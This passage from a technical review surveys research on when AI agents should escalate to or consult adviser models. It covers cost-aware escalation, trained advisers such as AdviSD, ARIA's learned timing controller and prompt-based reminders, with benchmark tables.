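| Change to the prompt or settings | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State that a wrong action costs four times as much | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
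| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs by itself improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points and had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, although DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write that it has no effect.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure and write out the calculation. If the stated accuracy is 70%, the expected penalty for answering alone is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The penalty for escalating is 1, so the model should escalate. The trained model chose correctly almost every time, including on film recommendations, which weren't in its training data. Without the accuracy figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. This matters in practice because a working agent is rarely told how likely it is to be right.

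Other researchers train the agent on the task itself. Sowietzki and colleagues' SWE-Protégé teaches a smaller software agent to recognise when it needs an expert and to act on the expert's guidance. ARIA leaves the working model unchanged, so it can improve only the timing of requests for help. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) reward agents for correct answers and penalise them for asking a human expert. They then train the agents on the expert's answers, so each request may also reduce the need for later ones.

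### Advisers that can stay silent

The adviser can also decide when to give advice. In *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen3-8B model reads the conversation before each response from a more capable model and either gives advice or replies that it has none. The table shows results on BFCL-v3, which tests the use of software tools over several turns.

| Adviser | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
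|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| A second copy of the working model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained only on task results | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B trained with AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

The untrained adviser could also stay silent, yet it slightly lowered both models' average scores on this test and a second one. These drops are small enough to be due to chance, but the option to stay silent wasn't enough to make a weak adviser useful. After training, the same small model helped more than a second copy of the much stronger model it was advising.

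The training teaches the adviser to concentrate on advice that affects whether the task succeeds. Agrawal and colleagues describe an agent that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number. After a failed booking, a reviewing model might suggest better advice for both steps, but only the advice about the number would prevent the failure. Learning from the suggestion about the search can make the adviser worse elsewhere.

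AdviSD estimates whether a piece of advice mattered by calculating how likely the working model's recorded response was with the advice and without it:

c = average over tokens of [log p(token with advice) − log p(token without advice)]

The adviser's own model supplies these probabilities, so c only estimates the advice's effect on the working model. AdviSD learns from a suggested correction if the absolute value of c is larger than it would be for 95% of advice borrowed from unrelated tasks. It also learns from cases where the adviser gave no advice but the reviewer marked advice as needed. When Agrawal and colleagues instead chose the same number of corrections at random, scores fell to 62.9% with Gemini and 60.6% with Claude.

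Advice can substantially lower a model's score on tasks it already does well. On the telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.5% alone and 83.6% when a second copy of itself gave advice. With the adviser trained by AdviSD, but not on these tasks, it scored 92.4%.

An adviser that speaks only at the start can also learn when not to give advice. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) ran an agent with several different strategies on each training question and recorded which one worked best. If none beat the agent's usual approach, the adviser learned to recommend no special strategy. On a test of financial research, an agent from the company Samaya scored 56.6% with the adviser's help and 52.9% without it. The agent's own high-effort setting scored 56.0% and cost more. Advice at the start did little in the ARIA experiment, but ARIA's adviser, unlike Koyluoglu's,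 had not been trained on the agent's past failures.

### An outside controller or the agent's own judgement?

When Sowietzki and colleagues let the orchestrator decide, it asked for advice only 0.4 to 0.6 times per task. Between 64% and 77% of its requests came in the last third of the work. On τ²-bench, the figure was 76%, compared with 7% for ARIA. Anthropic also reports that its models tend to ask too rarely on coding tasks unless the prompt specifies when to ask.

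However, the orchestrator's few requests seem to have been useful. On SWE-bench Verified, it made 41 requests per 100 tasks, and the success rate was 11 points higher than without an adviser. If the requests caused the whole gain, more than one in four turned a failure into a success. The same calculation gives about one in nine for ARIA and one in 25 for random timing. A first request probably helps more than a third or fourth, so this comparison favors the orchestrator. Still, its main weakness seems to have been asking too rarely rather than asking at useless moments.

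An agent may fail to ask for help because nothing looks wrong. ARIA's training works like a small experiment on this, because the system chose at random whether to consult in the same state. On SWE-bench Verified, when the latest output was clean and the agent had received no advice yet, consulting just before delivery raised the success rate by an estimated 54 percentage points. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 15 to 85 points, and the researchers had chosen training tasks that at least one of the two models could solve. Consulting before delivery also helped when the agent had already received advice, by an estimated 24 points on SWE-bench Verified and 33 on Terminal-Bench. A rule based on error messages or the agent's own uncertainty would miss many of these cases.

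Telling the agent to ask more often had mixed results in Anthropic's tests. A reminder before the second turn raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's. On tasks where the model would normally have first asked at the seventh turn or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. A stricter prompt, requiring a call before any file was changed, raised Haiku's success rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4. A similar prompt helped Opus on tasks where it had been asking too little but led to needless calls on others, leaving almost no overall gain.

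A learned controller can adapt the timing of requests to the kind of work, but it needs many attempts with known outcomes and may learn chance patterns in its training data. The researchers trained ARIA three times on each benchmark, and the resulting tables often differed on when to consult. The most consistent choice, which appeared in eight of the nine tables, was to ask just before delivery when the output was clean and the adviser had already given advice. Developers could adopt that check as a fixed rule without training a controller, and let the agent decide whether to ask earlier.

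Such a rule would help only if the agent responds to the advice it gets. Anthropic's suggested prompt tells the model that if the adviser contradicts evidence the model has already found, it should raise the conflict with the adviser in one more call instead of silently changing course. Software could handle ignored warnings in a similar way, by withholding the result until the agent has either changed its work or told the adviser why it hasn't.
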